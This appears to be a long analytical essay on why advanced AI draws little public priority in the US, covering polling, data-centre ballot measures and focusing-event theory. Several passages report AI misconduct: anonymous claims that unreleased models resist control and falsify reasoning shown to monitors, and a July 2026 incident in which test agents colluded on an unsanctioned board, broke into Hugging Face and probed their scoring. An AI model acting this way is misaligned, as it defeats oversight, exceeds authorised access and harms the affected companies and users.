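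Perhaps people don't have the catastrophe in mind when they think about AI. *The Influence of Different Types of Trust, Perceived Objectivity, and Perceived Risk*, which applies Slovic's method to AI, cautions that people may not think of AI as a hazard. People also often see technologies as safer if they find them useful, according to *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2024). Denise uses AI to write her emails, including apologies to the dental supplier, and it is hard to dread a tool that helps with such things. But usefulness can't be calming many Americans overall, because most voters in the NBC News poll saw more drawbacks than benefits in AI.

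Nuclear war is the closest comparison, because it is also a dreaded future catastrophe. Trippenbach and colleagues discuss *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about a nuclear attack on the United States that affected public opinion. They say it succeeded because nuclear war was never abstract. People had seen photographs of Hiroshima, and millions remembered the bombing of cities in the Second World War. But the adults in Fiske's review, who felt and did little about nuclear war, had presumably seen those photographs too. A clear picture of a danger may help a film succeed, but it did not keep nuclear war on most people's minds.

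### Concrete messages against abstract ones

The most direct evidence about AI itself comes from the message test in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*. On 20 and 21 October 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues showed 1,063 Americans messages about AI on six themes: jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each theme had three messages. Each person answered 15 questions, and for each one picked, from four randomly chosen messages, the most and least likely to make them do something, such as sign a petition or contact a representative. Because people had to choose, they couldn't call every message compelling.

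Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Messages about existential risk did worst overall and ranked last or second-to-last for most groups, though they came fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

It is less clear that abstraction is the reason. Losing a job is easier to picture than extinction, but it is also more likely, sooner and more personal, and many people already worry about money. A better comparison is between existential risk and weapons of mass destruction. Both themes involve mass death that hasn't happened, and the weapons messages, which come with familiar images, did better, as we would expect if abstraction were the reason. But Trippenbach and colleagues think that world events at the time probably raised the score for weapons. Each theme also had only three messages, so one badly worded message could noticeably change its average. A message about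 an AI therapist lowered the average for the mental health theme. Without it the average was zero, meaning that people picked the other two messages as best about as often as worst.

The test also compared AI messages only with each other, so even the winning message about jobs might not have made anyone rank AI above prices as a concern. And what people say would move them to act is only a guide to what they would do. In focus groups, people cared a lot about their jobs but rarely connected the threat to politics. They often thought it was up to them to retrain.

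Besides abstraction and growth bias, the paper attributes low attention to the avoidance of death. It draws on terror management theory, which holds that people reminded of their mortality become defensive and cling to their existing views. This is hard to reconcile with the abstraction argument, because people only need a defence against a message that feels threatening, and extinction is supposed to be too vague to feel that way. Each explanation could be true of different people. The paper acknowledges that it infers all this psychology from other subjects and has no experiments showing that it applies to AI.

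The paper's advice goes further than its evidence. It recommends that campaigners talk about jobs and children first, then steer the resulting pressure towards safety testing, independent audits and liability rules, which would also reduce the risk of catastrophe. The message test gives some support to starting with jobs and children, but nothing in the study tests whether the pressure can then be redirected. The paper warns that such campaigns could stall at measures like age limits for chatbots.

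### Bringing the danger closer

If Denise is unmoved because the danger feels remote, making it feel closer should make her care more. Climate campaigners have long hoped for a similar effect. According to *Psychological distance and pro-environmental behavior*, researchers often recommend making climate change feel closer, but there is little evidence that doing so is enough to change behaviour. Much of the support is correlational. People who feel that climate change is close tend to act more, but they may feel that way because they already care.

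Experiments can get around this problem by making a randomly chosen group feel closer to a risk. Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *The As-If Machine*, did this with an AI system that helps people write a story about their own lives in a possible future. In the first experiment, with 1,007 American adults, one group spent about six minutes using the system to write about having to wait 14 months for a specialist because the government had cut funds for training scientists. In the second, with 894 participants, the story was about a cyberattack on satellites that disrupted their daily lives. Other participants read an expert's story on the same subject or used the system to write about something unrelated, such as meeting a celebrity. The table gives the effect of the personal story in standard deviations.

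| Outcome and comparison | Science funding | Satellite security |
|---|---|---|
| Feeling of closeness, against the expert's story | 0.36 | 0.38 |
| Feeling of closeness, against unrelated writing | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Support for policy, against the expert's story | 0.16 | 0.54 |
| Support for policy, against unrelated writing | 0.10 (not significant) | 0.67 |

The stories made both risks feel closer by almost the same amount, but support for policy rose clearly only for satellites. So a risk can come to feel personal without much change in what people want done about it. Ashkinaze and colleagues had expected a larger change for satellites because opinion on them is less polarised. In the science experiment, the effect on policy attitudes was close to zero among people already fairly familiar with the subject.

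The experiments weren't about AI risk, and it is hard to say which of their two subjects AI resembles more. Like science funding, AI is a familiar subject on which the parties have moved in opposite directions. But few people know much about how an AI system could escape control, so a personal story about that might work as well as it did for satellites. However, the satellite experiment only measured how much people supported action on one issue when asked about it. Denise would already express worry if asked about AI, but she would still name prices first.

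## AI that people do not see, and the data centres they do

People can overlook even the AI that already exists. Much of it works inside other products, where few people think of it as AI. The most capable systems are also easy to miss, because they excel at tasks most people never do or because their makers haven't released them. People who don't notice AI have little reason to mention it to pollsters. Data centres are a good test of this explanation because they are the part of AI that anyone can see from the road.

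### AI inside other products

On Denise's way to work, her phone directs her around roadworks. Her bank blocks a payment that looks like fraud, and a social media app puts her cousin's photographs above the local news. All of this depends on software that has learned patterns from data. Most specialists would count that software as AI, but Denise would say she used AI once that day, to write an email.

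Computer scientists call part of this the "AI effect", in which people stop calling something AI once a machine does it reliably. The computer scientist Larry Tesler defined intelligence as "whatever machines haven't done yet." Planning a route, reading handwriting and playing chess were all AI research problems, and they became ordinary software when programs could do them well. Pamela McCorduck, a historian of the field, described critics who answered each success by saying that it wasn't really thinking.

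The AI effect is the tendency to stop calling a technology AI once it works. If the public thinks this way, AI can never seem to advance. But the evidence for the effect is mostly researchers' complaints about not getting credit. Chatbots don't fit it well, because they have worked tolerably for four years and people, including the companies that sell them, still call them AI.

Mark Weiser, a computer scientist at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, wrote in *The Computer for the 21st Century*, a 1991 article, that "the most profound technologies are those that disappear." One of his examples was the motor. A factory around 1900 often had a single engine that drove all its machines through shafts and pulleys, and everyone who worked there would have noticed it. Later, each tool had its own small electric motor. Weiser counted 22 motors in the shop manual of a typical car, and drivers hardly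 think about them. People stop noticing what they have learned to use well, just as they read a street sign without deciding to.

The sociologist Susan Leigh Star wrote in *The Ethnography of Infrastructure* (1999) that people normally notice infrastructure when it breaks, as when a server goes down or a bridge washes out. She added that infrastructure for one person can be a problem for another. Most people climb a staircase without thinking about it, but it is a barrier to someone in a wheelchair. Similarly, someone can ask a chatbot for a recipe without thinking about the data centre that runs it, but a resident whose bedroom faces the cooling fans will notice it.

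Surveys have found that many people don't recognise AI in everyday products. In December 2022, about two weeks after ChatGPT appeared, Pew Research Center asked 11,004 American adults six multiple-choice questions about which everyday products or services used AI. Only 30% got all six right. The question about fitness trackers was the easiest, with 68% answering correctly, and the one about spam filters was the hardest, with 51%. In the same survey, 44% said they did not regularly interact with AI. Two years later, Gallup asked about six common kinds of product that contain AI, including navigation and weather apps. In the past week, 99% of respondents had used at least one, but nearly two-thirds did not realise they had used AI.

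The gap seems to have lasted. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (2026) reports that 21% of 1,320 American citizens surveyed in June and July 2026 said they had not used AI in the past month. Most of them probably own a phone with a map app that uses AI. They may have taken "AI" to mean chatbots, which would now be a reasonable reading.

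All this explains why people underestimate how much AI they use, but it does little to explain why they don't make advanced AI a priority. If Denise had answered all of Pew's questions correctly, she would know that AI sorts her email, but nothing more about whether a future system could escape its makers' control. She might even feel safer, because her spam filter has done her no harm beyond hiding an invitation.

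### Progress that users cannot feel

In *Is AI Hitting a Wall or Moving Faster Than Ever?*, the journalist Garrison Lovely (2025) argued that people judged AI by the chatbots they used, which still made silly mistakes such as miscounting the Rs in "strawberry". But AI was improving fastest at technical work. According to OpenAI, it had gone in about a year from barely beating chance on PhD-level science questions to outscoring experts in their own fields by nearly 20%. The top score on a test of fixing real problems in open-source software had risen from 4.4% to about 72%.

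Most people would not notice such gains because they don't do graduate-level science. Lovely feared that politicians and the public would therefore ignore these gains, while AI companies moved towards automating AI research.

Lovely cited one study as a sign that AI was already speeding up science. It reported that materials scientists discovered 44% more materials with the help of AI, but MIT later disowned the paper after an internal review. Lovely's main point, that ordinary users don't feel these improvements, doesn't depend on the study.

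The gap he described may now be wider. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Madison Mills (2026) reported on 24 November that both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than the ones they sell. More than two dozen sources told her that these models had been difficult, if not impossible, to control in internal tests, and that many employees no longer believed the companies could release them safely. Staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only, and some wanted to stop training new ones. OpenAI told her that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold back even if that hurt its own interests.

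Her sources are anonymous, and outsiders can't measure how much stronger the unreleased models are. But if companies did keep their best systems to themselves, people would learn less and less about the state of AI from using a chatbot. Some sources said the most advanced models hide their reasoning or produce a false version of it for the people monitoring them, so even the researchers may not see everything.

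The public can still find out that these models exist. An Anthropic mathematician used one to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians had failed to prove for more than 150 years. Denise can read about that over lunch, but she can't feel the difference, because the proof doesn't help her write her email.

Most American adults told AP-NORC that AI was developing too quickly, a result that tests one step of Lovely's argument. If people judged AI only by what they notice when they use it, they should think it is improving slowly. They may also go by what they hear, or they may be reacting to how fast AI is spreading and not to how capable it is.

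### More than a billion users

The spread of chatbots has made AI one of the most visible technologies in the world, but noticing it has not been enough to make it a public priority. OpenAI said in its *DevDay 2026 Recap* in September that it had 1.2 billion weekly users. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center survey, 59% of Americans had used AI at least a few times in the past month, and 34% had used it many times or almost every day. These people know that they are using it, but only about one person in a hundred names technology as the country's most important problem.

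Familiarity with AI might even reduce attention to it. People might assume that the chatbot they use for emails is a fair sample of AI, and so underestimate the most advanced systems. Or they might know how strong the best systems are but find AI too ordinary to mention, like Weiser's motors. Suppose a friend tells Denise about the Riemann proof. If her chatbot has given her too low an opinion of AI, she will be surprised and might start to worry. She will say that computers have always been good at maths if AI has become ordinary to her.

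The Annenberg survey doesn't distinguish between these possibilities, but it gives some idea of how much familiarity could matter.

| Use of AI in the past month | Expect AI's impact on the country to be negative | Oppose new data centres in their area |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 54% | 64% |
| Light | 40% | 60% |
| Many times or almost every day | 29% | 60% |

The differences in expectations remained after the researchers controlled for party, age, gender, education, income, race and religion. When they considered both AI use and how much people had heard about AI, only use predicted a less negative outlook. This doesn't prove that using AI makes people less negative about it, because people who dislike AI may avoid it.

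Suppose, though, that using AI does calm people. The share of Americans expecting a negative impact would fall from 39% to about 36% if people who never use AI came to share the views of light users, and to 29% if everyone came to share the views of heavy users. But Pew's yearly measure of concern has stayed flat since 2023, even as chatbots have spread, and concern has risen among adults under 30, who are probably among the heaviest users. Either familiarity does little to reduce worry or something else has offset its effect.

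AI could still have become ordinary even if it worries people as much as before. People can keep disliking something, and say so when asked, long after they stop bringing it up.

### Data centres on the ballot

Data centres are much easier to notice than spam filters or unreleased models. They cover large areas of land, use a great deal of electricity and need water for cooling. A proposal to build one in the next field is close on every dimension of psychological distance.

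On 3 November 2026, voters in ten states decided 41 local ballot contests about data centres, and opponents of development won 40. According to *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026), voters approved 27 measures that limited or opposed data centres, including five full bans, twelve partial bans and three six-month moratoriums. They rejected 13 measures that would have allowed or endorsed development. Opponents lost only in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters turned down a review requirement for certain developments. *Voters have decided on 47 measures related to data centers in 2026* (McCauley, 2026) adds the year's six earlier contests, all of which opponents also won, and lists four more for December.

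The 41 results represent fewer than 41 separate judgements. Nine of the measures were non-binding, and four were rezoning proposals in a single Ohio town, Wilmington. *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) reports that Ohio had 21 of the 41. The towns were also not a fair sample of the country. *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) reports that more than half of the measures began as citizens' initiatives, so many of these towns already had residents angry enough to collect signatures. But the margins were large, with 77% of voters voting against data centres.

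National polls suggest that most other places would vote the same way. Gallup's *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* reports that 71% of adults opposed a data centre in their area in March 2026, compared with 53% who opposed a nuclear power plant. Opposition to nuclear plants has never gone above 63% since Gallup began asking in 2001. *Cool your servers! Voters reject data centers* (Balara, 2026) reports that a July poll of 1,003 registered voters found a 40-point margin against building data centres locally (Fox News, 2026). The University of Virginia's *Data Center Opinion Project* (2026), which surveyed more than 3,200 adults, and a CNBC poll quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Data Center Push Faces Voter Backlash* (2026) found similar majorities.

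Axios' *Data centers become the face of AI backlash* (2026) describes a poll with a different result. In May, Milltown Partners, a firm that advises leading AI laboratories, surveyed 6,872 registered voters. Slightly more of them supported a data centre near their home than opposed it, although 49% also wanted a moratorium on new ones.

| Poll, 2026 | Oppose one nearby | Support one nearby |
|---|---|---|
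| Annenberg Public Policy Center, February–March | 49% | 21% |
| Gallup, March | 71% | about 25% |
| Milltown Partners, May | 34% | 38% |
| University of Virginia, June | 65% | under 20% |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center, June–July | 61% | 14% |
| Quinnipiac, September | 72% | 21% |
| CNBC, October | 63% | 13% |

The polls differ in wording and in whether they offer a neutral answer, which a quarter of people chose in the summer Annenberg survey. The safest comparison is between that survey and its spring version. Opposition rose by 12 points in the about four months between them.

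Data centres had much less influence on national elections. NewsRadio 600 WMT's *Survey* (2026) reports that registered voters in five battleground states did not consider them a major priority. According to EconoTimes, 30% of registered voters told Gallup in October that data-centre construction was extremely important to their vote for Congress, while 47% said the same of the situation in Iran. Voters rated the issues rather than ranking them. In Ohio, Sherrod Brown made data centres central to his successful Senate campaign and called his opponent "the face of data centers". His party gained seats in much of the country that day, so his victory is weak evidence that the issue won votes.

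### What opponents object to

When Gallup asked opponents in April to explain their opposition in their own words, half mentioned the use of resources, mainly water and energy. The other main answers were quality of life (22%), the effect on living costs (20%), pollution (16%), economic effects (14%) and a negative view of AI in general (14%) (The Washington Times, 2026). The most common words among opponents in the University of Virginia survey were "water", "resources" and "environment".

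In *Data center developers face mounting resistance in the U.S*, Udinmwen (2026) reports that 90% of public comments at local government meetings were negative, citing water and power. People who are content rarely go to such meetings, so the percentage exaggerates the opposition, but the complaints match those in the polls. Jamil Davis, who canvassed in northern Florida for Black Voters Matter, told Mahoney that residents brought up utility bills and data centres "almost every time".

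Some of the harms have already happened. TechSpot's *Data center backlash isn't about AI, it's about who pays the bills* (2026) describes muddy water from household taps in Georgia, a problem that reports linked to a data centre. In Michigan, residents compared the constant noise from another data centre to a vacuum cleaner in the living room, and the operator was fined for breaking a local noise ordinance.

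Brent Buchanan, the Republican pollster, heard focus group participants call data centres "soulless" buildings where "nobody actually works", Adam Mills reports in Newsweek. Some wondered whether the centres would expand surveillance or help companies collect personal information. Explaining that data centres support satellite navigation and Netflix did little to persuade them. They replied that those services already worked, so they saw no need to build more. This is consistent with Star's account, as participants took the working services for granted but saw the building as a new problem.

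### Are the votes about AI?

Tamilla Triantoro, a professor of business analytics at Quinnipiac University, told EconoTimes that AI "faces a public acceptance test when it acquires a physical address". On this reading, Americans were uneasy about AI all along, and data centres gave them something physical to object to. Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns, supports this reading. He said the voters he heard from felt that the world was spinning faster and slipping out of their control, and weren't angry about any one thing AI was doing.

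The writer Andy Masley takes people's objections to data centres at face value. In a review of the polling, he argues that the backlash is mostly about data centres themselves and what people believe they do to water, power and land, and that many of these beliefs are wrong. Masley worries about dangerous AI and says he would find it more satisfying if the public secretly did too. He also admits that his conclusion is convenient for him.

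Several results support Masley. Opposition to local data centres rose by 12 points in the Annenberg surveys, but general views of AI did not change. The share expecting AI to have a negative impact on the country was 42% in spring and 39% in summer, a difference within the margin of error. In both surveys, 68% said the government had done too little to regulate AI. Growing fear of AI therefore can't explain the rise, though long-standing fear still could if people who had disliked AI for years had only now found a way to act on that dislike.

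The differences between users and non-users are harder to reconcile with the idea that opposition to data centres is mainly opposition to AI. People who never use AI were 25 points more likely than heavy users to expect it to harm the country, but only four points more likely to oppose a local data centre. If the idea were right, the gap on data centres should be much larger. Supporters of Donald Trump's MAGA movement also separate the two questions. In the CNBC poll, 55% of them wanted companies to keep developing advanced AI while Congress worked on regulations, and 27% favoured a pause. Yet more of them opposed a data centre within ten miles of home (40%) than supported one (29%).

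The University of Virginia researchers also asked non-supporters what one-time tax rebate for every resident would win them over. The median answer was $10,000, though 22% would accept only sums above $1 million. The median looks more like compensation for a nuisance than for a threat to humanity. This inference is weak because the offer was hypothetical, and someone who fears AI might reasonably take the money because blocking one building wouldn't stop the technology.

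But AI does play some part in the opposition. Among opponents, 14% gave reasons that Gallup classed as negative views of AI, and 13% gave reasons it classed as specific worries about AI. Masley points out that the two groups might overlap, so between 14% and 27% of opponents mentioned AI. Since 71% of adults were opposed, that is roughly 10% to 19% of all adults. Far more people give AI as a reason for opposing a data centre than name technology as the country's most important problem. Gallup's question was about data centres for AI, so it had already brought AI to mind, and that prompting is central to this reading.

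People also seem to dislike the AI in an AI data centre. Masley cites a poll in which AI data centres did meaningfully worse than traditional ones. Respondents may have been reacting to AI or, as he says, to the AI centres often being far larger. Dislike of the companies is a less likely cause, because Amazon and its warehouses are popular.

An earlier study shows why it is hard to settle the matter by asking people for their reasons. The Salata Institute's *On data centers, local vibes matter more than electricity prices* (2026) reports a November 2025 survey of 1,000 Americans. People who thought a data centre would lower electricity prices were 36 points more likely to support one than people who thought it would raise them. About half of that gap disappeared after controlling for beliefs about pollution, jobs, growth and quality of life. Quality of life mattered nearly three times as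 much as any other factor. But someone who says a data centre would make the town a worse place to live may be thinking of traffic, or of a "soulless" building that serves a technology they distrust.

Most opponents have probably never lived near a data centre, which complicates both readings. In the Milltown poll, only 8% of them knew of one near their home. That figure means little without the share of supporters who knew of one, but Axios also reports that Pew found in April that living near an existing or planned data centre has little effect on people's views. So people came to oppose data centres mainly by hearing about them, and a story about a dry tap or a doubled bill is easy to understand even in a town where neither has happened.

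This weakens the idea that AI gets attention once people can see it. People can easily imagine a data centre next door even if they have never seen one, and it might raise their bills. It also needs permission from a council or from voters, who can refuse. The ballots can't show which of these features matters most, and an unreleased model has none of them. For the fight over data centres to draw attention to advanced AI, people would have to extend their worries from the building to the systems inside it. They showed no sign of doing so between spring and summer of 2026, when the Annenberg surveys recorded their largest shift on any AI question but expectations of AI itself did not change.

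## The absence of a single crisis

Fights over data centres happen one town at a time, but other issues have reached a whole country at once after a widely known disaster. A common explanation for the low priority of advanced AI is that it has had no such disaster. This was hard to test until a possible example occurred in July 2026, when AI agents run by OpenAI broke into another company's systems. Gallup asked Americans about the country's most important problem every month before and after the break-in.

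### How an event moves an issue

The political scientist John Kingdon coined the term "focusing event" in 1984. He thought that problems often need a push before people in government notice them, and that the push could come from a disaster, a powerful symbol or even a policymaker's personal experience. Thomas Birkland, in *After Disaster*, a 1997 study of earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents, made the idea narrow enough to measure. DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues (2021), in *During Disaster*, quote his definition, which comes to five conditions:

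- The event is sudden.
- It is relatively rare.
- It does harm, or shows that worse harm is possible.
- The harm falls, or could fall, mainly on one place or one community of interest.
- Policymakers and the public learn of it at almost the same time.

Birkland calls an event that meets these conditions a *potential* focusing event, because nobody can know beforehand how much attention it will draw. Including potential events also makes the theory testable, since it could never be wrong if it counted only events that had already changed the agenda.

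Kingdon described what happens next in terms of three "streams" that usually run separately. The problem stream contains the problems competing for officials' attention. The policy stream contains solutions that specialists have already proposed. The politics stream consists of who holds office, what interest groups want and what politicians believe the national mood is. When the streams meet, a "policy window" opens, and someone with a solution ready can attach it to the problem that has suddenly drawn attention. The window closes when the press and public turn to other things.

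Birkland found that outrage over the visible damage from the 1989 *Exxon Valdez* oil spill ended a 14-year deadlock in Congress over oil spill legislation, and the Oil Pollution Act followed in 1990. The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant led to less change. Its effects were intangible, and politicians were already divided over nuclear power.

Attention also doesn't guarantee new policy. DeLeo and colleagues note that school shootings regularly dominate the policy agenda but seldom change the law. They cite research finding that a single event rarely creates an opportunity for policy change, and that such opportunities tend to arise as experience of a problem accumulates.

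This theory is limited in what it can explain about polls. *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting* (Birkland, 1998) reports that most focusing events change the dominant issues on the agenda of a policy domain, such as the officials, companies and campaigners who deal with oil spills. An event could transform what these people discuss without changing what members of the public tell Gallup.

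### A danger that arrives in small steps

Officials usually learn about slow dangers from what Kingdon called indicators, the statistics that track a problem. Birkland used the bird flu of 2005 as an example. Unlike an earthquake, a flu pandemic is something experts can see coming, and the evidence builds up case by case.

Much of what worries AI researchers has built up gradually. AI's share of Anthropic's approved code, for example, rose by roughly five percentage points a month between January 2025 and May 2026. This greatly changed how one of the leading companies works, but it didn't happen on any single day, and a five-point monthly rise is not much of a news story.

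Slow accumulation can also leave existing arrangements in place. Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) describes a "policy monopoly", in which a stable set of institutions controls both how people define an issue and who has a say in it. Policy can stay the same for years, then change abruptly when the monopoly breaks down.

The line between an indicator and an event is blurry, however. DeLeo and colleagues point out that the 2009 swine flu and 2014 Ebola epidemics grew so quickly that the rising counts of sick and dead people had much the same effect as a sudden disaster. AI indicators might do the same if they rose fast enough, but most of them measure what the systems can do, and readers have to work out for themselves why that might hurt anyone.

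### Smoke without an alarm

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher who has warned about AI since the 2000s, thinks that no sign will ever be clear enough to show that it is time to work on the danger. He wrote *There's no fire alarm for artificial general intelligence* (2017) in response to people who thought it was too early to start and expected to know when the time had come. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is roughly what "advanced AI" means here.

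His argument starts from an experiment that the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley published in 1968. Students sat in a room filling out a questionnaire while smoke began to pour in. Yudkowsky gives these results:

| Who was in the room | How many responded to the smoke |
|---|---|
| One student alone | 75% of students |
| Three students | 3 of 8 groups |
| One student and two actors feigning apathy | 10% of students |

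In five of the eight groups, nobody reported the smoke, even when it was thick enough to make the students cough. If each of the three students in a group had been as likely to respond as a student alone, the chance that none would respond would be 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.25, or about 1.6%, so almost every group should have responded. Eight groups is a small sample, but chance alone would very rarely produce a gap that large.

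Psychologists call what happened in the groups pluralistic ignorance. Each student tries to look calm to avoid seeming foolish, checks whether the others are worried, and sees that they look calm. A fire alarm solves this problem, even though it is weaker evidence of a fire than smoke is. Yudkowsky could not remember ever leaving a building because of an alarm and finding a real fire. Once an alarm rings, everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, and nobody has to be embarrassed about walking out.

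Yudkowsky predicted that many signs would precede AGI but none would be a clear warning, because people would always be able to argue about what the signs meant. Even the people closest to a breakthrough can misjudge how near it is. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew two years later. In 1939 the physicist Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, three years before he oversaw one. Impressive results are also easy to explain away. After a computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, people could conclude that chess was easier than it had looked.

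Expert forecasts did not serve as an alarm. Yudkowsky cites a survey in which one group of AI researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people within 44 years. Another group, asked about every *occupation* instead, gave the same odds for 121 years. One of his readers objected that the second group had first answered questions about specific jobs, which may have pushed their final date back. Either way, a forecast that can change by 77 years with the form of the question will not move people to act.

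*What is an “AGI fire alarm”?* distinguishes a fire alarm from a "warning shot", an incident such as an AI trying to break out of a laboratory. A warning shot shows that something can go wrong, while a fire alarm would be a sign people had agreed to treat as evidence that AGI was near. People once proposed beating humans at chess and Go, creating art and driving cars as such signs. AI has since done all of these, but there was still no wide agreement that AGI was imminent.

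Yudkowsky wrote mainly about researchers, and his argument applies only partly to the general public. Fear of looking foolish could well stop Denise from raising AI at dinner or going to a protest. It explains her answer to Gallup less convincingly, since her colleagues aren't listening to the call and most people admit to some worry when asked directly. She might still assume that her neighbours aren't worried. Pollsters could check whether people assume this by asking them how concerned they think others are.

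Another of his readers suggested that people obey fire alarms because schools drill them to. If so, a society could in principle create its own alarm for AI by agreeing in advance which result would count as one and what everyone would do in response. The 2023 extinction statement served part of an alarm's purpose by showing worried experts that others shared their concern, but it did not include a plan for what to do.

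### The objection that people would notice

The researcher Matthew Barnett argued in 2023 that many stories about AI catastrophe rest on an "assumption of an inattentive humanity". In these stories the danger grows and almost nobody outside a small community does anything serious about it. Barnett thought recent events had already shown this to be false. In a single year, while AI was still fairly harmless, it had prompted an open letter calling for a pause, the extinction statement, a congressional hearing, an international summit in Britain and an executive order on AI safety from President Biden.

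Barnett connected the fire-alarm thesis with an older picture of how AGI would arrive, in which a small team builds a system in obscurity that becomes overwhelmingly powerful within weeks or hours. In that scenario, the public would have nothing to react to beforehand. Barnett instead expected AI to improve visibly over many years, so that people would see particular systems fail, grow more afraid and demand stricter rules. He estimated a 60% to 90% chance that the United States would adopt safety rules before 2035 that included sensible requirements for detecting deception by the most powerful models.

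In a 2022 post, the AI safety researcher Marius Hobbhahn imagined a series of alarming accidents, including a model that tried to escape from its data centre. People in his story were concerned, but the news faded as quickly as news of an oil spill. The story now resembles the events of 2026. Stefan Schubert, commenting on the post, found the public's reaction implausible. He argued that people understand oil spills, and one spill doesn't make them fear a wave of others. He thought an accident with a new and poorly understood technology that grows more powerful every year should frighten them much more.

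Nearly all of Barnett's examples are of governments and experts taking action, and his prediction is about regulation. Yudkowsky's essay is about whether people will agree that the time to act has come. Neither was predicting answers to Gallup's question, and Barnett could be right about regulation even if 1% of Americans named AI for the next ten years. But if he is right that fear will grow as people watch AI systems fail, a conspicuous failure should have some effect on public opinion.

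### The summer of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. METR, an independent evaluator, found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had been communicating on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack (*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...*, 2026). They seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the test calculated their scores.

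Other companies later disclosed incidents. In September the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned, and Evan Hubinger, who works on AI alignment, gave his estimate of the risk. Some people dismissed such warnings as marketing. A resignation and an estimate can make news, but they are warnings of a danger rather than examples of it, so the break-in is the best candidate for a focusing event. It meets some of Birkland's conditions better than others.

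The July break-in at Hugging Face by rogue OpenAI agents was sudden for the public, since few people outside the field could have seen it coming. But International Business Times' *OpenAI Rogue Agents Hacked Hugging Face In July* (2026) reports that, according to researchers, warning signs had appeared two months earlier. OpenAI acknowledged that some early signs of unauthorised behaviour should have led to a faster response.

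Such attacks were also rare in July, when the Washington Examiner described this one as unprecedented. They may not stay rare. Rowe (2026), in *OpenAI models autonomously hacked into different AI company*, reports that OpenAI expected them to become more common as models got better at hacking. Repeated attacks could help the issue gain attention, if windows open through accumulated experience, or they could make the next break-in less newsworthy.

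The case that the break-in was **harmful, or revealed future harm**, is much weaker. According to *OpenAI Hugging Face hack* (Constantin, 2026), the agents reached four accounts, and researchers described the attack as noisy, old-fashioned and stoppable. Birkland's definition includes events that only reveal a possible harm, and hundreds of agents joining an attack that nobody had ordered seems to qualify. But the break-in resembles Three Mile Island more than the *Exxon Valdez* spill, because its significance takes several paragraphs to explain, unlike a photograph of a seabird covered in oil.

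Americans had not seen much harm from AI hacking in their own lives either. Edelman's *US adults are no more likely to face cyber incidents* compares polls that the research group Epoch AI and the polling firm Ipsos ran in June and September. The share of adults who had experienced a cyber incident did not detectably increase. The polls could have missed a small rise, and they might not capture attacks on company servers. But public attention depends on what people notice, and someone who judged the danger by her own experience would have had no reason to change her mind.

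**Concentrated on a place or community.** The break-in also meets this condition, because Hugging Face's users are a community of interest. But most of them work with AI and were already paying attention to it. People without an account there, like Denise, had less reason to notice the break-in.

**Known to policymakers and the public together.** OpenAI and Hugging Face presumably knew first, but newspapers were covering the attack by 22 July, and most politicians probably learned of it at about the same time as their voters. The details came out gradually rather than all at once: news of the four accounts at the end of July, METR's findings in August, and the report about earlier warning signs in mid-September.

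So the break-in met most of the conditions, but it clearly fell short on harm. It stayed in the news longer than the few days Hobbhahn had imagined, and it prompted officials to act. The Los Angeles Times reports that the state sued on 16 November and called the attack a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (*California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, 2026). This is the kind of effect that Birkland's theory predicts and Barnett expected.

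The public's reaction to the break-in is harder to judge. Pollsters do not seem to have published how many Americans heard about it, so there is no way to separate people who never heard of it from people who heard but were not concerned, and the two groups would need different explanations. The only hint is that Quinnipiac's question about AI in daily life drew almost the same answers in September as in March, so if the news frightened people, it barely changed how they responded to that question.

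### Ten people in a thousand

Gallup's monthly figures give a more direct test. The category that would contain most answers about AI is "advancement of computers/technology", and this is the share of Americans who named it as the country's most important problem in 2026:

| Month | Share |
|---|---|
| January to March | under 0.5% each month |
| April | 1% |
| May to July | under 0.5% each month |
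| August to October | 1% each month |

The figure went up in August and stayed up, which at first sight looks like a response to the break-in. Gallup finished its July interviews on the 19th, three days before the Washington Examiner's report, so August was the first month in which the news could have affected the answers.

But the numbers are too small to carry that conclusion. For a share *p* in a random sample of *n* people, the usual 95% margin of error is

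margin = 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

For a share of 1% in a sample of 1,000, the margin of error is about 0.6 percentage points, so a published 1% is compatible with anything from about 0.4% to 1.6% of the population. The real margin is somewhat wider because Gallup (2026) weights its sample.

Rounding may make the change look larger than it was. In a sample of a thousand, the table shows "under 0.5%" if four people name technology and 1% if six do, so two people could account for the whole difference between July and August. The figure had also reached 1% in April, three months before the break-in.

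Pooling three months on each side of the break-in gives stronger evidence than a single month, with roughly 3,000 people interviewed from May to July and 3,000 from August to October. If the unrounded shares were 0.3% and 1.0%, then 9 people named technology before the break-in and 30 afterwards, a difference very unlikely to happen by chance. If the shares were 0.4% and 0.6%, the numbers were 12 and 18, and chance could easily produce that difference. The rounded figures fit both cases. There may have been a small real rise, but its cause would still be uncertain because the September warnings and a good deal of other AI news came in the same months.

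The polls rule out a large effect. If the break-in had led even 5% of Americans to name technology, about 50 people in each Gallup sample would have done so. The share was nowhere near that in August, or in October after the September warnings. The war with Iran was competing for attention, so the same break-in might have had a larger effect in a quieter year.
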